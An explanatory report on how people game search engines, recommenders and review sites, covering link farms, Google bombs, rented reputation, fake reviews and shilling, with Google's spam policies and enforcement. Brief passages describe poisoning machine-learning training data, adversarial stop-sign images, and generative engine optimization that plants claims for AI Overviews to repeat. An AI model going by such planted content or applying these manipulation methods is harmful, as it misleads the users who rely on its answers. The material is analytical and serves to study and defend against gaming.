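# How users game deployed technology and how designers respond

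## What it means to game a system

People game a system when they try to get a better outcome from it by changing the information it collects, without having more of the quality it is meant to measure. For example, a shop games a review site when it buys praise for its own products. This report covers systems that rank, recommend or decide, such as search engines, video and shopping recommendations, credit scores, fraud filters and hiring software. These systems give their users, meaning anyone whose behavior they track, a reason to change that behavior. The designer, meaning the company or agency that sets the rules, then has a reason to respond.

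In September 2017 danah boyd (2017), founder of the research institute Data & Society, described this problem in *Your Data Is Being Manipulated*, a keynote at the Strata Data Conference in New York. One of her three claims was that people will game any system that draws on public signals such as likes, comments and reviews. She began with Google's ranking algorithm, PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page published in 1998 as graduate students at Stanford. They expected it to clear "junk results" out of web search. Instead, Google's rise made search engine optimization (changing web pages or links so that a search engine ranks them higher) more sophisticated. Social media added new targets, and by 2017, boyd said, five dollars could buy followers, likes or comments on almost every major site.

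danah boyd also predicted that people would next target training data, the examples from which a machine learning system learns the patterns it later applies. Researchers had long trained models on text from Reddit and Twitter, where almost anyone can post. Many engineers believed they could clean such data by dropping certain forums or words. She thought this would never stop people determined to get material into the data, a practice now known as poisoning.

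Her last claim was that software companies had let their internal testing lapse when they began releasing unfinished products and leaving the public to find the faults. That arrangement works badly when some members of the public are trying to cause faults. She wanted builders to attack their own systems during development, monitor how those systems change, and even invite "white hat trolls" to make trouble.

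The support for these claims was uneven. Nearly two decades of cases supported the first. For the forecast, boyd had her own observation of people experimenting with public data, and she conceded that most successful attacks of this sort were still happening in research. The one experiment she described, by the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, altered pictures of stop signs so that a neural network classified them as yield signs while a person still saw a stop sign. But those researchers altered the pictures that a trained model had to classify, not the data it had learned from. Their result shows that people can fool a model, which is a related but weaker claim than hers.

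### Why a reward makes a signal worth faking

A designer almost never observes the quality that matters. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but that hasn't happened yet. An employer wants to know who will work well, and looks at schooling, past jobs and test scores instead. In *The Algorithm Game*, the law professors Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) call the hidden quality the "key characteristic" and point out that the only way to avoid estimating it is to stop telling people apart, as a visa lottery does. Any other system needs signals, which are observable traces, such as a link, a click or a repaid loan, that it takes as evidence of quality. The decision rule is the function that turns signals into a rank, a score or an acceptance.

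The word "signal" has a stricter meaning in economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Michael Spence (1973) distinguished signals from "indices". Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, explain that a person can influence a signal but not an index. For example, a short applicant who learns that a warehouse prefers tall people for stocking high shelves cannot use that knowledge to game the hiring process. Gaming requires a trace that people can change and that is only loosely tied to the quality it is meant to indicate.

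Studies have found that the number of books in a household correlates strongly with how well the children do at school, so an admissions office could improve its predictions by counting books. But books are fairly cheap, and *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) observes that parents who know about the count can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The correlation came from households that had acquired their books without thinking about admission. The count instead measures which parents know about the rule and can afford the books once a place at the school depends on it.

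Economists call this effect Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when a government tries to use them for control. The law's familiar wording comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

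Taken literally, that is too strong. The law gives the direction of the change but not its size, which depends largely on the manipulation cost, or what a user must spend to change a signal by a given amount. In the school example, the cost of moving from 50 books to 100 is the price of 50 books. If a favourable decision is worth $V$ to the user, faking the signal costs $c$, and the user thinks it will work with probability $p$, then faking pays when $pV > c$. Suppose the parents value the place at $10,000 and the extra books cost $500. Buying them pays if the parents think the books have more than a 5 percent chance of changing the decision. Hardt and colleagues based a formal game between designer and user on this comparison.

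A designer needs a signal that is easier to produce for people who have the quality than for people who lack it. If a signal is equally hard for everyone, it separates only those willing to produce it from those who are not. Cofone and Strandburg illustrate this with an employer who announces that she will soon promote a hard worker. She learns nothing from an employee's promise to work hard, because a lazy employee can make the same promise just as easily. She learns more from several weeks of visible hard work, because that is harder for a lazy employee, though he may keep it up just long enough to get the promotion.

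Cofone and Strandburg therefore conclude that companies and governments overstate the threat of gaming, often to justify keeping their rules secret. A machine learning system may combine hundreds of signals in ways that are hard to follow, so gaming it would take the effort of changing many of them together. This argument is fair for a parole score that draws on addiction and postal code, but much weaker where a few signals that are easy to change determine much of the result. Cofone and Strandburg also grant that automation makes a successful trick worse. An interviewer who notices that every candidate has started to wear a suit can stop giving credit for suits, whereas an unmodified program returns the same result for the same input in every decision it handles.

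### The cycle of move and countermove

Gaming is therefore seldom a single event. Bambauer and Zarsky describe a "dance" of moves and countermoves, which breaks down into five steps.

1. The designer picks a signal that has gone along with quality in the past, and attaches a reward to it.
2. Users learn that the signal counts. The designer may publish the rule or somebody may leak it, and outsiders can often work it out from who gets accepted and who does not.
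3. Some users fake the signal, beginning with those for whom faking is cheapest or the reward largest.
4. The signal's predictive value falls, since it now comes from a mixture of people who have the quality and people who have paid to look as if they do.
5. The designer changes the rule or punishes the users it catches. Changes to the rule include adding signals, adding some randomness, revising the weights often, moving to traces that are harder to alter, and disclosing less.

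A new rule relies on its own signals, so the cycle can start again. It can also stall if users never find out what counts, or if faking the signal isn't worth the effort or expense, because the signal then keeps its value. The fifth step may not follow the fourth, because a designer has to notice the decline before responding to it. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but a search engine's designers never get comparable confirmation of which page deserved to come first.

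### Who games, and for what

boyd's own list of motives was "fun, profit, politics, ideology, and power". Profit needs the least explanation: a higher rank brings customers, and a better credit score brings a cheaper loan. Politics accounts for the "Google bomb", in which many people link to one page so that a search for a public figure leads to mockery of him. Amusement sounds trivial, but boyd took it seriously. When a loose network of internet users pushed the singer Rick Astley back to the top of the charts twenty years after his hit, they did it for the joke, and in her telling many of them learned from such pranks how to make material spread, a skill that later served worse purposes.

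Protesters game systems too, sometimes on behalf of other people. In 2016 more than a million Facebook users checked in at Standing Rock, the site of protests against an oil pipeline, because of a rumour that the police were using check-ins to identify demonstrators. Bambauer and Zarsky class this as obfuscation because the crowd added so many false check-ins that the data no longer exposed the people who were really there.

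People whose income depends on a platform may also game it just to keep up with competitors who already do. Rank is relative, so every seller or video maker who inflates a signal pushes down somebody who has not.

Gaming a system takes information, time and money, so not everyone can do it. Bambauer and Zarsky expect the wealthy and well educated to generally be better able to do it, though people with less money sometimes have more time or a stronger motive. Some people also refuse to lie even where lying is legal. Bambauer and Zarsky suggest that observers tend to describe gaming as cheating when poorer people do it and as shrewdness when richer people do.

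### What does not count as gaming

Gaming a system differs from really improving what it measures. Bambauer and Zarsky imagine an insurer that estimates health from food purchases and a Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps. A customer who takes up exercise and eats better raises the estimate and becomes healthier. A customer who buys carrots without eating them and straps the Fitbit to his dog is gaming the system, because he raises the estimate without becoming healthier.

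Gaming differs from ordinary use in its purpose. Someone who links to a page because she found it useful, or reviews a kettle because she likes it, produces signals without trying to influence the system. Under Bambauer and Zarsky's definition, a person games a system only if she knowingly tries to change the way it measures. This excludes accidents and confusion but does not require malice.

Writers disagree about whether gaming includes dishonesty. Hardt and colleagues define it as strategic conduct that is "not dishonest or against the rules" but brings an unintended advantage, which would exclude a faked review. Bambauer and Zarsky include rule-breaking and lies. The wider definition suits this subject better because a purchased link and a well-placed one affect the same signal in the same way, and because designers and users often disagree about what is permitted.

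Gaming a system differs, at least in principle, from breaking into it. A person who games a lender feeds its decision rule misleading conduct or answers, whereas an intruder who rewrites his own record in the lender's database bypasses the rule's normal inputs. American law does not draw this line cleanly. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal statute against hacking, to cases in which someone fools a machine learning model without breaking in, and found it "unclear" whether the Act applied. They worried about where a court could draw a defensible boundary. Altering a road sign so that a driverless car misreads it and wearing make-up that defeats face recognition rely on similar technical principles, but the first endangers lives and the second may be a reasonable defence against surveillance.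 The uncertainty also affects people who probe systems to repair them. Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, warned that testing a company's working system might breach the Act, whose interpretation was then disputed.

Using a credit card to build a credit history is hard to classify. People who hope to buy a house often take out a card, use it and pay it off because lenders look at that history. Bambauer and Zarsky count this as gaming because it does not make anyone a more responsible debtor. But paying off a card every month takes some income and attention, which lenders have good reason to care about, and people who lack them will find it harder to build the record. Some borrowers were also reliable all along but had no credit history. Building one changes their signal without making them more reliable, so it fits the definition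 of gaming, yet it makes the lender's estimate of them more accurate. Cofone and Strandburg allow for such cases, noting that strategic behaviour can correct a system's errors. Gaming can therefore be harmless, depending on whether it makes the system's decisions worse.

### Kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence on gaming can mislead in a different way. Records from deployed systems, such as a search company's penalties or a shop's deleted reviews, cover real users with real money at stake. However, they mostly contain gaming that somebody caught, and the company that caught it often compiled the record. Interviews and legal disputes provide evidence of people's motives and what they believe the rules to be, but people explaining their own conduct have reason to make it sound fair. Incident reports on machine learning systems show that a given manipulation can succeed outside a laboratory,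 but not how often, because nobody counts the attempts that failed or went unnoticed.

Mathematical models give exact results, such as how accurate a rule can remain once everyone responds to it, but they assume that users know the rule, know how much effort or money a response would take, and act on both. Real users may know neither. Experiments with people can isolate the effect of a rule by changing nothing else, but they usually involve small stakes and last a short time. In experiments on AI systems, a researcher can repeat an attack many times and count the successes. A high success rate does not show that anyone besides the researcher is attempting the attack, and it may not carry over to the next model.

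## What records of search engines show

Search engines have the longest public record of gaming, going back about thirty years. Website owners first faked the words on a page, then the links between pages, then the reputation of a whole site. More recently, they have generated very large numbers of pages automatically. Search engines kept the older signals as they added new ones, so most of the older tricks are still around.

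### Words on the page

Search engines of the mid-1990s ranked pages largely by how well their words matched the query. Brin and Page's *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* gives an example of how poorly this could work even without cheating. A major search engine had answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing only a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks". The standard formulas looked for the document most similar to the query, so they favored pages that contained little besides the query's words.

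In keyword stuffing, a website owner fills a page with popular search terms, even if they are unrelated to its subject. Such a page is very easy to write. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) described how a pornography site could add thousands of keywords to its home page in a colour that visitors cannot see, and so appear in searches on other topics. Many search engines also gave extra weight to words in a site's address, so some owners set up thousands of addresses, such as one for Canon lens cases and another for Nikon lens cases, that all led to the same machine.

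Brin and Page reported that metadata, the machine-readable descriptions that owners attach to their pages, had largely failed as a signal because owners abused any text that visitors would not see. Many companies already specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. A search engine can penalise invisible text, but owners can manipulate the visible text too.

### Links and link farms

Links seemed harder to fake because they usually come from somebody else. PageRank, the formula on which Brin and Page built Google, treats a link as a recommendation and gives it more weight if the page making it is itself well recommended. Let $N$ be the number of pages on the web, $\omega(q)$ the number of links on page $q$, and $d$ a "damping factor" that Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. The score of page $p$ is

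$$r(p) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{q \to p} \frac{r(q)}{\omega(q)}$$

where the sum runs over all pages $q$ that link to $p$. The first term gives every page the same small score. Through the second, each linking page passes on the fraction $d$ of its own score, split equally among the pages it links to. Brin and Page explained this with a "random surfer" who usually follows a link from the current page but sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random one. A page's score is the probability of finding the surfer there. (Their printed formula leaves out the division by $N$, which changes every score by the same factor and so leaves the ranking alone.)

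The small score that every page gets for free makes a link farm possible. Suppose an owner creates $k$ pages that receive no links and link only to a target page, which has no other inbound links. Each farm page scores $(1-d)/N$ and passes on $d$ times that amount. The target's score is therefore

$$r(\text{target}) = \frac{1-d}{N} + k \cdot d \cdot \frac{1-d}{N} = \frac{(1-d)(1+dk)}{N}$$

A page without inbound links scores $(1-d)/N$, so a farm of $k$ pages multiplies the target's score by $1+dk$, which is 86 for $k = 100$ and $d = 0.85$. If the target also links back to all 100 farm pages, some of its score returns to it, and the multiple rises to $(1+dk)/(1-d^2)$, or about 310.

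The pages in a link farm start with very low scores. A single link from a page with 10,000 times the minimum score and 100 outgoing links adds 85 times the minimum score, the same as 100 farm pages add together. A farm helps most where the competing pages have few good links. For more competitive searches, a site owner would rather have a link from an established site, and might pay for it.

Gyöngyi and colleagues measured how far website owners had succeeded in gaming search rankings by August 2003. They grouped everything the search engine AltaVista had indexed into 31 million sites and sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 buckets, each holding 5 percent of the total score. The top bucket contained only 86 sites and the next one 665. Gyöngyi then examined 50 random sites from each bucket by hand. Of the sites he could classify, almost 20 percent in the second bucket were spam. The proportion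 peaked at 50 percent in the ninth and tenth buckets, probably because an average spammer could not push a site any higher than that in the ranking.

### Spreading trust from vetted pages

TrustRank, the remedy that Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed, removes the free score. A person first vets a small set of "seed" pages. Only these receive the first term of the formula, in equal shares that add up to $1-d$, while every other page starts from zero. Trust then flows along links as PageRank does. The 100 farm pages now have nothing to pass on, and adding more would not help. To gain any trust, the owner needs a link from a page that already has trust.

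In 1998, Brin and Page mentioned a variant of PageRank that favours one page or a group of pages. They thought this could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system".

Vetting takes a lot of work, so the choice of seeds matters. Gyöngyi and colleagues ran PageRank with every link reversed, which picks out sites whose links lead, directly or through others, to large parts of the web. Many of the highest scorers were spam sites that had copied the entire Open Directory, a public catalogue of websites. The researchers therefore took the top 25,000 sites and dropped those missing from the major web directories. They examined the first 1,250 of the roughly 7,900 that remained and accepted 178, each run by a clearly identifiable institution or company. With these as seeds, the top five TrustRank buckets contained virtually no spam, although 31 percent of the classifiable sites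 in the eleventh bucket were spam.

TrustRank relies on good pages seldom linking to bad ones, but spammers had ways to get such links. They posted them on unmoderated message boards and built "honey pots", pages with useful content, such as copies of technical documentation, that attracted honest links and contained hidden links to spam. Honest sites also suffered if nobody linked to them, because their trust score was zero. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no inbound links.

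Another limitation of the test is that it shows how well TrustRank sorted existing spam, but not how well it would have held up once spammers responded to it. The spammers of 2003 had built their sites to beat other rules and had no reason yet to seek links from trusted sites in particular. *Topical TrustRank* (2006) still described the field as having no universal method for detecting every kind of spam.

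### Google bombs

Google also treated the text of a link as a description of the page it led to. Brin and Page did this because other people often describe a page more accurately than its owner does, and because link text can describe pages that contain no text, such as images. But it also let strangers decide what a page ranked for.

In 2003 bloggers began linking the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography on the White House website. The biography became Google's first result for the phrase, even though it did not contain those words. Bush's supporters responded by linking the same words to pages about Michael Moore and Jimmy Carter. Participants only had to post a link on a blog, and they were not paid.

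Google at first declined to intervene. In January 2007 it announced a change to its link analysis that replaced many of the prank results with articles about the prank. Its engineers explained that people had started to take the results for Google's own opinion. They did not publish the method, but that April Bush's page briefly ranked for "failure" again after White House staff had used the word on it. This suggests that Google had begun to discount link text that did not match anything on the target page.

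After Senator Rick Santorum made hostile remarks about homosexuality in 2003, the columnist Dan Savage invited his readers to invent a sexual meaning for "santorum" and set up a website to publicise it. The site stayed at or near the top of searches for the senator's name for years, and the 2007 change did not dislodge it. The link text described the page correctly, because the page was about the word. A rule that compares links with pages cannot detect that people made the links to embarrass somebody.

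### Rented reputation and mass-produced pages

A site owner who cannot attract links can publish pages on another site that already has them. Google generally assumes that a new page is about as good as the other pages on its domain, so a reliable newspaper's latest article can rank before anyone has linked to it. This also makes space on the newspaper's site valuable to people selling other things.

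Some people try to raise their pages in search results by using real signals that someone else's work earned. One method is to buy a domain name that an organisation has let lapse, along with the links the old site had collected. Google's examples include casino pages on the former site of an elementary school. Others rent a section of a working site. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) described outsiders placing material on an established site to exploit signals that the site had earned mainly with its own content. For instance, a medical site might carry a page about the best casinos.

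Mass-producing web pages for search traffic depends on low costs. A page about an obscure product may attract very few visitors, but an owner with 100,000 such pages does not need any of them to do well. If a page has a 1 percent chance of ever earning a $5 commission, its expected income is 5 cents. On average, the owner loses money by paying a writer $20 for the page but makes money if software produces it for a cent. Owners used software to copy and recombine text long before generative AI made it cheaper to produce text that reads as new.

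### A year of product-review searches

Product reviews attract this kind of content because of affiliate links, which pay a website owner a commission when a visitor clicks through to a shop or buys something. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked product review searches for a year. They used two public lists of product categories to write 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". For each query, they collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes searches on to Google. They did this on 24 August 2022 and then about every two weeks from 26 October 2022 to 19 September 2023.

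The researchers counted each page's affiliate links and measured the length, readability and repetitiveness of its text. They also sorted the most frequent sites by hand into categories. These included "review farms", which published shallow product lists in bulk alongside some editorial content, and "spam" sites, which had lists that looked machine-made and no real editorial content. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that applies a simple word-matching formula to 200 million popular pages.

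| Source | Pages with affiliate links | Review farms among frequent sites | Spam among frequent sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 16% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 15% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 15% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 10% | 3% |
| ChatNoir's whole collection | 2.35% | not measured | not measured |

Bevendorff and colleagues write in their abstract that most search results use affiliate marketing, but none of these shares reaches half. The contrast with 2.35 percent also overstates the problem, because the queries were for reviews and only 7 percent of pages in the whole collection were reviews. ChatNoir is a fairer but imperfect comparison. Reviews made up 39 percent of its results, compared with 54 percent for Startpage and 59 percent for Bing and DuckDuckGo, so some of its advantage may come from returning fewer reviews.

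Pages near the top had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive text. Position correlated almost perfectly with the average number of affiliate links ($r = -0.99$), but this figure compares averages for 20 positions, which removes nearly all the variation among individual pages. The researchers stressed that affiliate links cannot predict where a particular page will rank.

"Is Google Getting Worse?" considered whether, over a year, search engines were losing to spam, beating it, or seeing it come and go as each side adjusted. The third possibility fitted best. Many spam sites disappeared from Google's results within two weeks of a ranking update, and pages with affiliate links then slowly regained ground until the next one. Two of the more persistent sites, findthisbest.com and bestreviews.guide, often vanished for a while after an update. Some sites began as apparently legitimate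 review pages and later switched to mass-produced lists taken from Amazon.

Bevendorff and colleagues attributed the largest drop to two Google updates in August and September 2022. Their data cannot isolate the effect of those two, because they collected nothing between 24 August and 26 October, and Google's public list of ranking updates shows four in that interval, including a general "core" update and a spam update. Bing's most link-heavy pages also lost almost 70 percent of their affiliate links between February and August 2023. Bing publishes less about its updates, and the researchers could not tell whether it had acted against spam or benefited from changes Google made.

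A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect the quality of search across billions of daily queries. The point about scope is fair, because Bevendorff and colleagues chose reviews for the reason that commissions give their publishers an incentive to game the ranking. The results are therefore probably a poor guide to a search for a bus timetable. Gizmodo, which received the same reply, pointed out that Google had done much better than Bing and DuckDuckGo and had improved during the study.

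The findings on reviews have other limits. An affiliate link is not evidence of spam, since publishers that test products use them too. Nobody asked searchers whether the results had helped them. The series began in August 2022, so it cannot show whether Google had become worse over the preceding decade, as many of the complaints claimed. It also ended before the large changes to Google's spam policies in 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat since.

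### Google's rules and how it enforces them

Google's spam policies forbid a long list of practices, many of which correspond to the signals described above.

| Signal | Practices that Google forbids |
|---|---|
| Words on a page | Keyword stuffing, hidden text, and "cloaking", which means showing a search engine different content from what visitors see |
| Links | Buying or selling links for ranking, excessive link exchanges, automated link building |
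| Reputation of a domain | Reusing an expired domain for low-value content, publishing third-party pages mainly to benefit from the host's ranking signals |
| Number of pages | Generating or copying pages in bulk without adding value, and "doorway" pages that funnel searchers to another page |

Google added the rules on expired domains, rented reputation and bulk content in March 2024. Other rules protect visitors rather than the ranking. In April 2026, for example, Google's *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (2026) prohibited sites from interfering with a browser's back button, which a site can do without faking any ranking signal. Owners had two months to comply before enforcement began on 15 June.

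Many of Google's rules depend on the site owner's purpose. Owners may sell links as advertising if they tag them in the page's code so that Google does not count them. They may also publish an outsider's article, unless they do so mainly to take advantage of their site's ranking. Google's reviewers cannot observe an owner's purpose, so they check whether a section matches the design and quality of the rest of the site, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. Google's example of a likely violation is an unsigned article about CBD oils on a business publication's site. The article is copied from a marketplace that sells the oils, and readers cannot reach it from the site's menus.

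Automated systems do most of the enforcement, including SpamBrain, which Google describes as its AI-based spam-prevention system. For some violations, a Google employee reviews the site and applies a manual action, a penalty that lowers the affected pages in search results or removes them. Google notifies the owner, who can fix the problem and ask for another review. Moving the offending pages to a new section of the site may count as an attempt to evade the policy. Since 30 August 2026, manual actions for rented reputation have had no effect on searches made in the European Economic Area. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) attributes this change to discussions with the European Commission.

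The public can report spam to Google, and since April 2026 Google may use these reports as grounds for manual action, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. The reports give Google more information, but a competitor could now try to trigger a manual action by reporting an innocent site. The main protection against this is the human review before any manual action.

Search engines often ban a practice long before they can detect it automatically. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that Google first penalized link spam manually, then released Penguin, an automated update, in 2012, and used SpamBrain against unnatural links in December 2022. Google announced its policy on rented reputation in March 2024, began enforcing it by hand that May, and was still developing automatic detection in 2025.

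The newest target is the AI-generated answer. Google now shows AI Overviews, summaries above the ordinary results, and offers AI Mode, a more conversational search. Both draw on web pages, so site owners have a reason to practise generative engine optimization (GEO), or changing published text so that AI-generated answers mention or favour it. According to PPC Land, practitioners had noticed by May 2025 that a company could publish a list naming itself the best in its field and have an AI Overview repeat the claim. Researchers have since tested such manipulation in experiments.

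On 15 May 2026 Google changed its definition of spam to cover manipulation of AI responses in its search engine. Schwartz printed the old and new wording together in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The old definition covered techniques for deceiving people or manipulating Google's systems into "ranking content highly". The new one broadens this to featuring content prominently, and adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as an example. Google called the change a clarification, and it added no new prohibited practices. On the same day Google published a guide to optimizing pages for its AI features, so it evidently does not regard all generative engine optimization as spam.

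Google also releases "spam updates", which are notable improvements to its automatic detection. It listed one in 2025 and four between March and September 2026:

| Start of update | Time to complete |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2026 | 19 hours, 30 minutes |
| 24 June 2026 | 2 days, 1 hour |
| 18 August 2026 | 2 days, 16 hours |
| 24 September 2026 | 13 days, 16 hours |

Outsiders learn little else about Google's spam updates. PPC Land noted that Google did not disclose which kinds of spam the June update targeted, and it found no list of targets for the August update either. Consultants try to infer the targets from the sites that lose traffic. After the August update, GSQi, a search consultancy, examined a site that consisted of product links and text copied from Amazon and had stopped appearing for more than 14,000 queries. The site closely fits Google's description of "thin" affiliate pages,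 and the timing makes the update the likely cause. But a few sites chosen by a consultant cannot show how many similar sites escaped, or how many decent ones lost traffic by mistake.

### Did the 2024 leak help people game Google?

In May 2024 two SEO specialists, Rand Fishkin and Mike King, publicised about 2,500 pages of internal Google documentation that had become public by accident. The pages listed more than 14,000 attributes that Google's software could store. Some concerned clicks on search results, and one was called "siteAuthority". Google's representatives had often played down the role of such signals. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from incomplete or outdated information.

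The leak could have made gaming more attractive by showing site owners which signals were worth faking, but the documents did not include the weight Google gives each attribute or establish which attributes it still used for ranking. An owner who read them learned that Google recorded clicks, but not how many fake clicks it would take to change a page's ranking or whether Google would filter them out.

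There seems to be no published measurement of whether gaming increased after the leak. A convincing one would need to track the same queries before and after May 2024, ideally on Bing as well, since a leak about Google's signals should affect Google's results more. Bevendorff and colleagues used a suitable method, but their data end eight months before the leak. Even with later data, any change in the results could have come from Google's own actions instead. Google finished a 45-day core update in April, started enforcing its policy on rented reputation in May, and began a spam update on 20 June.

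### Spam that leaves no record

Penalty counts are a poor guide to the amount of gaming. Suppose a search engine removes 1,000 spam sites one month and 2,000 the next. Spam may have doubled, or there may have been 10,000 spam sites in both months while the detection rate rose from 10 to 20 percent. Google's four spam updates in 2026 could likewise reflect more spam, better detection or a decision to announce smaller improvements.

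Samples that outsiders draw from the results are more informative, because they include spam that the search engine has missed. Gyöngyi and colleagues found spam among highly ranked sites this way, and so did Bevendorff and colleagues. But people examining sites can count only the spam they recognise. The two researchers who sorted sites for the 2024 study agreed 76 percent of the time, and most of their disagreements were over whether a site was a review farm or something better or worse. They settled these disagreements in the site's favour, so their spam counts are more likely to be too low than too high. They might also both have missed a carefully written page that somebody paid an established site to publish.

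Independent sampling is also awkward. Google's spam policies prohibit automated queries without its permission, including those that check how pages rank. This makes it harder for spammers to test their tricks, but the rule also applies to researchers who want to measure how well the tricks work.

Spam that a penalty has deterred is harder still to count. If a casino operator doesn't rent a page on a medical site because Google might demote the page, there is no page to find. A search engine with very effective penalties and one that nobody had tried to game would produce similar records. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the penalty, for example by enforcing a rule against only some randomly chosen sites, and then see what owners did. The owners would also have to know which group they were in, since a penalty deters only people who expect it.

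## What records of recommendations, reviews and streaming show

Recommender systems, which choose videos, products or songs for people who may not have searched for anything, learn mostly from what their audience does, whereas search engines mostly judge what website owners publish. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra, 2020) traces the standard method, collaborative filtering, to the assumption that people who shared tastes in the past will go on sharing them, so a system can predict what someone will like from the behaviour of similar people. Many people never leave a rating, so recommenders also treat a click as a sign of interest and a long viewing time as a sign of satisfaction. Anyone who controls many accounts can fake all of these signals. Creators and sellers can also get them from real people by using misleading thumbnails to win clicks, delaying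 endings to keep viewers watching, or offering refunds in exchange for five-star ratings.

### How fake profiles move a recommendation

Researchers call the use of fake ratings to manipulate a recommender system "shilling", after the shill, a seller's accomplice who pretends to be an eager customer. Suppose a film service predicts how Ana will rate a new film by averaging the ratings it got from the two users most similar to her. The service measures how far apart two users are by adding up the differences between their ratings of three older films.

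| User | Thriller 1 | Romance | Thriller 2 | New film | Distance from Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 | ? | |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cho | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Dev | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Fake 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Fake 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Without the fake profiles, Ben and Cho are closest to Ana, and the service predicts a rating of $(2+1)/2 = 1.5$. The first fake profile replaces Cho and raises the prediction to $(5+2)/2 = 3.5$. The second replaces Ben and raises it to 5, so the service recommends a film that Ana will probably dislike. The film's distributor could do this without seeing Ana's ratings, because it only had to guess that people who love thrillers tend to dislike the romance.

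The same two profiles raise the film's average rating among all users only from 2.3 to 3.4. They affect Ana's prediction more because it depends on a few similar people, and the distributor can choose which users the profiles resemble. Real services use far more data, so shifting a popular film's predicted ratings would take many more fake profiles, but a new or obscure item with few ratings is still vulnerable.

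Many recommenders no longer look up neighbours. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) describes a system that represents every user and item as a list of numbers and recommends the item whose list best matches the user's. A distributor can still use fake profiles to pull a new film's numbers towards the tastes those profiles imitate. The designer can respond by searching for groups of accounts that rate the same items in the same way, which forces the distributor to spend more on varied and believable account histories.

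Some research on attacking recommenders is little guide to what a seller could do, because it tests changes to a model's internal parameters, which sellers cannot edit. Deldjoo and colleagues cite an experiment that found a model fragile to such changes. Carefully chosen changes cut a standard measure of ranking quality by 21.2 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for random ones.

There are few public records of shilling on recommender systems in actual use. In December 2002, Amazon's page for a book by the television preacher Pat Robertson suggested a sex manual for gay men as something other shoppers had looked at. Amazon removed the suggestion and said it had not resulted from ordinary shopping. Manipulation of reviews is better documented because anyone can read reviews and compare them across products.

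### Hotel and restaurant reviews

Fake reviews imitate real ones, so researchers can seldom identify them by reading. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) instead compared two travel sites with different posting rules. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months, so a fake review required a booking and a credit card transaction. In October 2011, the researchers collected the reviews of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized and large American cities.

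The gap between the sites proves nothing by itself, since their users may have different tastes. TripAdvisor's reviewers were in fact harsher, giving hotels 3.52 stars on average compared with 3.95 on Expedia. Mayzlin and colleagues therefore examined whether the gap was different for hotels with a stronger motive to cheat. If $T$ and $E$ are the shares of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor and Expedia, the quantity of interest is

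$$(T_1 - E_1) - (T_0 - E_0)$$

where 1 stands for hotels with a strong motive and 0 for hotels with a weak one. They also adjusted for differences such as a hotel's class, age and type of location.

They theorized that the owner of a single hotel has more reason to fake reviews, because he has less to lose if caught and keeps the profit. A company with 41 hotels can help only one of them with a fake review, but exposure may hurt all 41. When an executive of an Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning badge on that hotel and removed reviews from others in the same group.

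The results fitted this theory. The gap in five-star reviews was 2.4 percentage points higher for independent hotels than for chain hotels, and 3.1 points higher for hotels with small owners than for those with large ones. An independent hotel with a small owner therefore had a gap 5.5 points higher than a chain hotel with a large owner, or about seven extra positive reviews for a hotel with the average 120. Hotels also seemed to post bad reviews of their neighbours. Having an independent hotel with a small owner within half a kilometre raised the gap in one- and two-star reviews by 4.7 points, or about six extra negative reviews, compared with having no neighbour.

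TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more than Expedia's do, which would explain the positive reviews without any fraud. The negative reviews are harder to explain this way, because guests would have to dislike a hotel based on who owns the hotel next door, and dislike it more on TripAdvisor than on Expedia. But the method measures only differences between groups of hotels, so if every hotel posted ten fake reviews on TripAdvisor, the estimate would not change.

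Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, used the reviews that Yelp filtered out as a proxy for fakes. Yelp's software filters reviews that it flags as unreliable, but visitors could still read them on a separate page. The software had filtered roughly 16 percent of the restaurant reviews they collected, and these were more extreme than the rest. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones had more filtered positive reviews, chain restaurants had fewer, and restaurants facing new competition had more filtered negative reviews.

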